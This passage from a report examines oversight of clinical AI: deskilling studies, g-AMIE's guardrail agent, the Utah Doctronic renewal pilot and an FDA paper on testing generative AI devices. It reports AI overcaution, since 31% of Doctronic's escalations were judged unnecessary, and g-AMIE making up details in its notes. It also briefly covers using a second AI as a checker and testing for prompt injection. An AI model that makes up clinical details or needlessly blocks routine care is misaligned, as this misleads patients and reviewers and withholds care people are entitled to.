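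That rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

But the centres' workload also changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors might have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Venet Osmani, a professor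 of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the earlier 28.4%, which gives another reason for doubt. If the doctors had only become worse at working without help, the software should have kept the rate at least as high as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. A change in patients or workload explains the figures at least as well.

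A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. It counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
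|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. After its removal, six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two were unchanged.

The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary lapse in attention could explain both results. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and the additional adenomas missed in Poland may have been mostly small, since detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. With only 13 doctors, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest decline.

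It also can't show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach et al., 2025) found that such training improved later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. No colonoscopy study can establish whether a doctor who only approves an agent's prescriptions will still be able to write good ones in five years.

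### Guardrailed AMIE

The best case for workable oversight comes from guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that Vedadi and colleagues tested. It interviews the patient by text chat but may not give a diagnosis or personal advice. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician then reads the note beside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

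Doctors don't have to be present during the chat, so one doctor can review cases whenever there is time. That doctor remains responsible for the decision.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career primary care physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant each interviewed the patient, and none of them could give advice. More experienced physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

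| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different doctors and cases. If the saving held in practice, a doctor could handle about two-thirds more patients in the same time. This would help a lot during a doctor shortage, though it is far less than the six- to sevenfold gain that Doctronic claims for its clinic.

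The human groups were at a disadvantage because they had no special training in interviewing by text or in withholding advice, which runs against how doctors normally work. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities. It's still impressive that the reviewing physicians preferred working with g-AMIE's interviews without knowing which ones were g-AMIE's.

The results for the review itself are much less encouraging. The independent raters judged that physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made them worse in 13. The raters approved of the final decision in only half of the cases. The reviewing physicians found the work tiring, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long, and they wanted a way to question the patient directly.

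The physicians did, however, consistently correct details that g-AMIE had made up or recorded incorrectly, including some that could have affected care. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Some edits may have scored badly because the reviewers and the raters had different ideas about what a note is for. The study shows that this kind of oversight can work in a reasonable amount of time, but it doesn't show that physician review made the advice safer.

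### Whether a doctor makes a strong system worse

The Khoslas and their co-authors predict that doctors will eventually spoil more of an accurate system's decisions than they correct. The arithmetic partly supports them. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches six of ten errors but also looks at 990 correct actions. If the reviewer wrongly changes more than six of those, or about 0.6%, review adds more errors than it removes. This limit falls as the system becomes more accurate. If the reviewer still catches six in ten errors, the limit is 6.7% for a system with a 10% error rate but 0.06% for one with a 0.1% error rate, or about one wrong change in 1,700 correct actions.

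Several trials fit the prediction. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* lists two later trials, one on managing patients and one published in 2026, in which AI improved doctors' performance but doctors using it still didn't clearly beat AI alone.

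However, these trials tested doctors who could take or ignore advice, not doctors supervising a system that acts. They also used written cases, which gave doctors little chance to discover something missing from the record, such as the supermarket ibuprofen in the earlier example. The lung pathology trial shows that doctors and AI together can do much better than doctors alone. Errors also fell at Penda Health in Nairobi, where the software checked the clinicians' work rather than clinicians checking the software's.

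Counting all errors equally also favours the software. A doctor who orders ten unnecessary blood tests but stops one fatal dose lowers the system's accuracy, even though they save a life. The Khoslas' prediction is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks where the system has all the information and mistakes are about equally serious, and nobody has yet shown that it holds for open-ended care.

### A second AI as the checker

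A second AI could check every action in seconds, without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. It should do best when it has a clear question to answer. In g-AMIE, the checking agent only has to look for individual medical advice, and raters found no reply that definitely contained any. A similar agent could check whether a new drug is on the patient's allergy list.

Judging whether a diagnosis is right is harder, but some evidence suggests that AI can help with that too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and a rating averaged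 from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points.

This result is promising, but the researchers had planted the errors. Other models had a good chance of recognising them, because nothing suggests they would have made the same mistakes. Those models may well share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own, and the trial doesn't show how often a warning light would appear for such mistakes.

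Shared errors can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose the checking AI misses five of the ten daily errors in the earlier example for the same reason the agent made them, and catches 80% of the other five. Six errors remain. A doctor who still catches 60% would reduce these to 2.4, which is better than the four that get past a doctor alone. But the doctor may check less carefully after the second AI approves the work, and errors that both systems missed may be harder to spot. If the doctor catches only 30% of them, 4.2 errors get through, slightly more than with no second AI.

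Using another company's model as the checker may reduce the overlap, but giving it the original record instead of the agent's summary probably matters more.

### When oversight reduces harm

Human review is most useful when the reviewer can get information the system didn't have. For that, the reviewer needs access to the original record and a quick way to contact the patient, which g-AMIE's reviewers lacked.

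The reviewer also needs enough time, so a clinic should require individual approval only for the most dangerous actions, such as the diabetes agent's insulin changes, and review a sample of the rest. The clinic should use simple rules to identify dangerous actions rather than relying on the agent's assessment, because an agent that has misinterpreted a case may also misjudge its risk.

Clinics should measure how well their reviewers perform. One way is to add known errors to the review queue and block them from reaching patients. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Clinics should also count how often reviewers change correct actions for the worse, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Repeating these tests every few months, and including cases that doctors have to handle without the software, would also show whether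 skills are fading.

If a clinic finds that its doctors catch 20% of the agent's errors, it would do better to give them fewer cases and better information, or to stop the agent from taking the riskiest actions. Telling doctors to be more careful is unlikely to fix the problem, since the physicians in Pakistan followed bad advice even after 20 hours of training.

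## What the first systems allowed to act have shown

A few clinical AI systems are already allowed to act without a clinician checking each result, or are scheduled to be. The oldest read one kind of image and answer one question. Newer systems renew prescriptions or adjust insulin, and almost everything known about them comes from periods when a doctor still checked their work or a fixed rule chose the dose.

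### Eye photographs and normal chest X-rays

IDx-DR, eye-screening software the FDA authorised in 2018, works in primary care practices. A staff member photographs the retinas of a patient with diabetes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another screening in 12 months, or rejects the photographs as too poor to read.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the software in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's answers with those of an expert reading centre that had more detailed images. The software found 87% of the people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Both results beat the targets the researchers had set in advance (85% and 82.5%). Missing about one affected person in eight is tolerable mainly because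 a missed patient should have another test within a year.

The permission covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and only photographs from one specified camera. Pregnant patients and people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss need a specialist instead. A positive result leads to an appointment and never directly to treatment.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and a radiologist reads everything else. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays but was confident enough to report only 28% of the normal ones. Those made up 7.8% of all the X-rays,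 so a hospital's radiologists would have about one in 13 fewer to read. Lowering the confidence required would reduce their work further, but the system would then miss more disease.

Both products, like the mammography software in the MASAI trial, take one kind of input and return one of a few possible answers, so their developers could estimate the error rate before anyone relied on the software.

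### How a renewal works in Utah

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the state's agreement with Doctronic as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the procedure.

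The patient creates an account, proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

The patient then answers the software's questions about what the drug is for, whether it works, and any side effects, new symptoms, new illnesses or allergies. The questions also cover other medicines and supplements, and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit its guidelines, the software renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The limit on renewals without a medical visit depends on the drug.

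The list has 191 medicines, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs as a precaution. Stanford scholar Michelle Mello, who warned of scope creep, considers most of the medicines low risk, Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, whose safety depends partly on kidney function, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. The state dropped two drugs after the Medical Licensing Board objected to the programme, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

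The price is unclear. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal, which Doctronic said covered identity checks and retrieving records. But under the agreement, patients won't pay for identity checks, and Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes renewals as currently free.

### Three phases, and the one Utah has reached

The agreement requires approval in advance for the first 250 patients, review afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review of a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals.

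Other accounts of the review rules differ from the agreement. Medical Economics says that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The agreement lists at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health, so the first phase could take 2,250 decisions instead of 250. For the second phase, Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample, which would miss most individual errors, whereas the agreement requires a review of every case.

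The Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal in October 2026. Fierce Healthcare had described the same arrangement about seven months into the pilot. By these accounts, the system has not yet sent a renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval, although much of the press coverage calls it autonomous. The pilot has therefore produced evidence about the software's recommendations, but not about what happens when it acts alone.

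### The published results

In May, the state released data from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

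Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. Unnecessary escalations made up about 9% of all cases (31% of 28%), and renewals that a physician questioned made up about 6% (9% of 72%). Making the software less cautious should reduce unnecessary escalations but will probably increase the share of questioned renewals. The state said that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it.

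Doctronic prefers a higher agreement figure, 97%. When a physician questioned a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and in 97% of all renewals at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. This procedure can only raise the score, because the 91% that the first physician approved never went to a second physician who might have objected. If two physicians had reviewed every case and each had independently objected to 9%, both would have approved only about 83%. The 91% figure is fairer, although the 97% figure has some value because some disagreement between doctors is normal.

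Later figures are less favourable. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and published an account on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), which summarises that account, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, reviewers raised safety concerns and both physicians disagreed with the AI.

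The AI granted fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests, or about a quarter, although it recommends renewal in 72% of cases. The two percentages probably have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the software made a clinical decision, because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that isn't on the list. Because most requests didn't lead to a renewal by the AI, the pilot has so far saved doctors less work than the 72% suggests.

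If those fewer than 600 renewals included all 13 disputed ones, more than 2% were disputed. A doctor could stop each of them because the first phase requires approval in advance. At the same rate, 10,000 renewals a month in the third phase would include more than 200 that two doctors would have opposed, and a sample of 5% to 10% would contain only 10 to 20 of them. Since the doctors sample once a month, some patients with a 30-day supply would have taken most of it before a doctor checked any of that month's renewals.

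The state's own assessments have been milder. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limited harm to typical users. It said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough questions about medical history.

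Nearly all these numbers come from Doctronic or its physicians. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports Mello's criticism that there were no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. The state has since begun a review with ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. This is an improvement, but a volunteer review isn't an official audit.

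### What agreement can and can't show

The agreement rate needs a baseline, because a doctor who approves nearly every renewal will agree with almost any system that recommends renewal. If Utah's reviewers would have renewed every prescription whose escalation they called too cautious, they would have approved roughly 74% of all cases (91% of the 72% the software recommended renewing, plus 31% of the 28% it escalated). A system that chose which cases to renew at random would then have scored about 74%, so 91% shows that the software can separate simple cases from doubtful ones to some extent. Part of the gap may come from deference, if the reviewers saw the software's recommendation before deciding.

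A bigger problem, which this calculation leaves out, is that the agreement rate can't detect errors caused by information the AI failed to gather. The state counted a renewal as appropriate if the physician approved it on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose 50 patients in 1,000 have a problem that the interview misses, such as declining kidney function. The software recommends all 50 renewals, the reviewer reads the same interviews and approves them, and the published data include 50 more agreements, just as they would if those patients had no problem.

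Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues point out in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public materials don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The agreement requires the software to ask about blood tests, but a patient may not know which test was due or what the last one found. For example, doctors set the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, largely by a blood test.

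The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compares the information available to the software with what doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. The comparison is fair, but the published data include no ordinary renewals, so they can't show whether renewal by the software or by a clinician is safer.

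A better study would use a random sample of requests. A physician who hadn't seen the software's recommendation would read the full medical record, phone the patient and decide. Researchers would then count how often the software had renewed a prescription that the physician would have stopped. They could do the same for renewals by ordinary practices. Each case would cost far more than reading a transcript, but researchers would learn more about hidden problems from 300 such cases than from several thousand agreements.

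Doctronic's pre-launch evidence has a similar weakness. The company's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent care video visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's two founders are among the study's authors. The study also tested how the system diagnoses new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on noticing what has changed in a patient who already has a diagnosis.

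### The rule of three

Doctronic has also said that the pilot has had no adverse events. How reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious harm is p, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

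(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier estimates of how many test cases a developer needs use it.

| Cases without serious harm | True rate could still be as high as | Serious harms in 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
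| 600 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But Doctronic's first phase ends after 250 cases, which is too few to distinguish a very safe system from one that seriously harms one patient in 100.

Even this reading is generous to the pilot, partly because a physician approves each renewal in the first phase. A clean record would therefore reflect the software and the physician together, and provide little evidence about the software alone, which is what the third phase depends on.

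The rule also assumes that someone notices every harm, but Doctronic must report a bad outcome only if it learns of it. A patient who faints from low blood pressure two months later may go to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic. If Doctronic learned of only a third of serious harms, seeing none in 250 cases would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3.6%.

The cases may not be independent either. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. Several renewals for one healthy patient test the system less than the same number spread across different patients.

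Finally, the limit applies to the average across all the medicines. Spread evenly over 191 drugs, 250 patients would be fewer than two per drug. A safe record for antihistamines does not show that the AI can renew flecainide safely. The stricter rule of 250 decisions per class would help, but it would still group drugs with very different risks. Reaching 250 in each class would also take years at the present pace. If the AI has completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months across nine classes, the average class has had fewer than 70.

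### UpDoc and the rule that sets the dose

UpDoc, which helps patients adjust basal insulin at home, is the nearest real product to the diabetes agent in the earlier example. It has an FDA 510(k) clearance (K253281), which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since 2016, the FDA had been clearing comparable apps that adjust basal insulin according to a rule chosen by a doctor.

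Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. In such a system, a doctor might choose the rule "add two units if the morning glucose has been above 130 for three days, and never if any reading was below 80". The conversational part collects the readings and explains the new dose. The rule sets the dose, and the same numbers always produce the same dose.

This would explain why MedTech Dive, which found no regulated use of generative AI in US devices, didn't count UpDoc. The product is a medical device because of its dosing function, and by Innolitics' description no generative model performs that function. It is also reasonable to count the whole product, including the conversation, and call UpDoc the first exception. Either way, the clearance sets no precedent for letting a language model choose a treatment.

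Even with a fixed rule, the conversation still carries some risk. If a patient says "one seventeen" and the software records 170, applying the rule correctly will produce an increase that the patient doesn't need. Limiting the size of each change keeps that mistake small, and asking the patient to confirm the number would catch many such errors.

The evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small trial of an earlier system. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), UpDoc's founders and their colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 32 adults to a voice assistant on a smart speaker or to standard care for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant reached their best insulin dose after a median of 15 days, while more than half of the others hadn't reached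 theirs when the trial ended. Glucose was under control in 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant and 4 of the 16 without it.

A plausible reason for this large difference is that the assistant could check in every day, while patients in standard care often had to wait for a clinician to change the dose. But the trial ran in 2021 and 2022, before developers could build on today's language models, so it supports frequent adjustment by a rule but provides little evidence about a modern model's conversation. It was also far too small to test safety. If the assistant caused a dangerous low in one patient in 20, a group of 16 would still have none 44% of the time.

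### Utah's newer pilots

Utah has added further programmes without waiting for Doctronic to finish its first phase. Legion Health is allowed to renew some psychiatric medicines, according to Stanford Law School. In October the state approved August AI to renew prescriptions for chronic illness, Expect Fitness for pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health for acne. It also signed agreements with two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These agreements will use third-party evaluators, which the Doctronic pilot lacked at the start. None of these programmes appears to have published patient outcomes yet.

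Nolla's software, unlike Doctronic's, starts new treatment. The patient scans their face with a phone and fills in a medical history, and the software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the Medical Licensing Board will oversee the reviews, so the state seems to have learned from the earlier dispute.

| Review by a physician | Doctronic, under its agreement | Nolla |
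|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Afterwards, a sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

If 100 patients had no serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That is weak evidence on its own, but the worst likely effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using them the same day. Utah can reasonably accept less evidence for an acne gel than for a blood thinner, but Doctronic's agreement applies the same numbers, 250 and 1,000 patients, to its whole list.

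## How much evidence to require before use and how much after

Utah wrote its evidence requirements into agreements with individual companies. National regulators need rules that cover all products of a given type, and most of their medical device rules are designed for products that change little after they go on sale.

### Why device rules fit these systems badly

In the United States, a device maker tells the FDA its product's intended use and supplies evidence of how the product performs. If the maker later changes the product in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally has to apply again. This process works well for a product with one fixed task, such as the mammography software in the MASAI trial.

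A health chatbot is much harder to fit into this process. In a passage Eglovitch quotes, the FDA acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing to be practical. The intended use is also difficult to enforce. A company might offer a chatbot to explain blood test results, but users can ask it about chest pain. Crowell & Moring list the underlying model, the prompts, the way the product retrieves information and its safety filters among the parts that may change after launch, and a developer can alter thousands of answers by rewriting a prompt in a minute.

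A product's performance can also change even if the product stays the same. Lenz points out that under US quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release. If a clinic starts treating older patients with weaker kidneys, the diabetes agent may make more mistakes without any design change.

As of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device that keeps learning while in use, according to Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian health directorate. But a product that doesn't learn can still change suddenly if it uses another company's model and that company replaces the model.

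### What the FDA might test

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper explores a different approach. The paper is not guidance or policy, and the FDA says it doesn't set expectations for the evidence in future applications.

Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient she might meet, so they test a sample of her knowledge and skills, and supervisors then watch her work. The FDA is considering a similar sequence for generative AI. A maker would first benchmark the product without patients, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. The amount of evidence required would depend on where the product falls on the FDA's risk grid.

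The maker would have to test the product as users will receive it, not the foundation model alone. This is sensible because tools can change a product's performance as much as they did for the oncology agent described earlier. Under this rule, a good score for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't count as evidence for every product that uses it.

Innolitics sets out ten elements that benchmarking could cover. The FDA would choose among them according to the product's use and risk.

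| Element | What a test would look for |
|---|---|
| Emergencies and escalation | Recognising danger in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Resisting manipulation, prompt injection and gradual drift, without refusing too much |
| Calibration and deferral | Avoiding false confidence, especially when evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
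| Gathering and analysing information | Asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation and measurement | Doses adjusted for weight and kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Clear and considerate language that doesn't pressure users or encourage automation bias |
| Robustness | Consistent answers when a tester repeats, rewords or reorders a question |
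| Performance across groups | Similar quality across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic competence | Planning within safety limits, noticing tool errors, stopping for a person before irreversible actions |

These match many of the failures in earlier sections, such as AMIE's growing confidence and the changes in models' advice after irrelevant edits. Agentic competence has only one row, but it covers many of the ways agents fail at long tasks. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA also asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act over several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review.

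The FDA would allow a language model to grade the results if it meets the same standard as a human expert, who must be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer. This would make large tests affordable. But the grader could still make the same mistakes as the product, so human experts should regularly grade a sample.

The paper sets no passing scores. Lenz objects that a maker should derive them from its design requirements, and that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Covington adds that the agency doesn't say how much evidence each part of the risk grid requires. A maker can therefore expect questions about escalation without knowing whether 95% or 99.9% would be good enough.

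### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

The FDA lists five ways to confirm performance, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the diabetes agent, they might look like this:

- Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the agent on old records and compares its proposed doses with what doctors chose.
- Shadow deployment: the agent works on current cases, but its proposals stay hidden from the clinic.
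- Standardised patient interactions: trained actors describe missed doses or symptoms of low blood sugar.
- Clinician adjudication: experts judge the agent's output in real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
- Prospective study: patients use the agent under a plan fixed in advance, possibly with random assignment.

The FDA says a prospective study might not be necessary in every case. For a tool that drafts X-ray reports, shadow deployment may answer most of the important questions. It is a much poorer test of an agent, because an agent's actions affect the data it receives next. Suppose an agent in shadow deployment proposes two extra units of insulin on Monday, and the doctor, who can't see the proposal, doesn't change the dose. On Thursday, the agent receives glucose readings that reflect the old dose. Nobody learns whether the increase would have caused a dangerous low,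 or whether the agent would have detected one.

Shadow deployment tests an agent's individual decisions but not the sequence they would produce. Simulated patients can partly test that sequence, but only as well as the simulation reflects the physiology and behaviour of real patients. An agent that repeatedly changes a dangerous treatment should need a prospective study, even if a tool that recommends such a change once does not.

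Whether a product passes also depends on what it is compared with. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA is considering comparing AI devices with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician. If the panel were right in 95% of cases and the median clinician in 80%, a product that was right in 88% would fail against the panel but pass against the median clinician. People who compare AI with the care patients get now will prefer the median clinician as the standard. But a median clinician may make few catastrophic mistakes, so a product should also have to match that clinician's rate of serious errors.

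The FDA concedes that some of these designs may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way and asks how makers should set sample sizes.

### Models supplied by another company

Many clinical products use foundation models whose training data and design the product makers can't inspect. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this makes it difficult to trace an error to its cause. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary master file. A model developer would give the agency confidential information, and product makers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission.

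Innolitics reports that the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, results for different patient groups, and promises to announce updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each product maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

A master file would save ten makers from asking the same supplier the same questions. But the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, and a developer that earns most of its income from other industries may not bother to file one. Hospitals and product makers could create an incentive by refusing to buy models without a file, but a small maker has little bargaining power. The promise to announce updates is probably the most valuable part, because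 a maker that doesn't know the model has changed won't know to retest its product.

### The comments and what came next

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the October 19 deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis grid as a guide to risk and evidence, but opposes using it to assign products to legal classes. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that without them, companies could classify similar products differently, or design around a category boundary instead of reducing risk.

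The Chamber also wants the FDA to test specific tasks and avoid broad claims of "competency", which is a good suggestion because a model's success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. The Chamber asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. These examples should distinguish tools that only advise from agents whose actions change later observations.

The Chamber's objection to treating products for patients as riskier by default is only partly convincing. The Chamber contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The first carries less risk if the patient waits for the appointment and the tool hasn't falsely reassured someone who needed care that night.

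The AMA, like the Chamber, asked for oversight that depends on risk. There is less agreement on who should monitor AI devices after launch. MedTech Dive reports that when the FDA earlier requested comments on this monitoring, patients called for stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed new universal requirements. Groups were disagreeing over existing law even earlier, in January 2025, when the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the FDA already had sufficient tools for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated ones (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

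In early November, the FDA was still planning its policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, has said the agency aims to issue formal guidance, both on generative AI in general and on narrower topics. This could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued key guidance only years later, but began approving manufacturers' plans for future changes to their devices in 2020. Individual products may again set the first precedents. In 2026, the FDA gave Breakthrough designation to at least two generative tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist. The designation offers help with development and review but doesn't permit sale.

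Congress may also have to act. Lenz thinks the FDA could fit the proposed pre-sale tests into its existing process but might need new powers for monitoring. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says new legislation is almost certainly necessary. Senator Bill Cassidy has since released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, which would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that the public can comment on it until December 1.

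### The argument for learning from use

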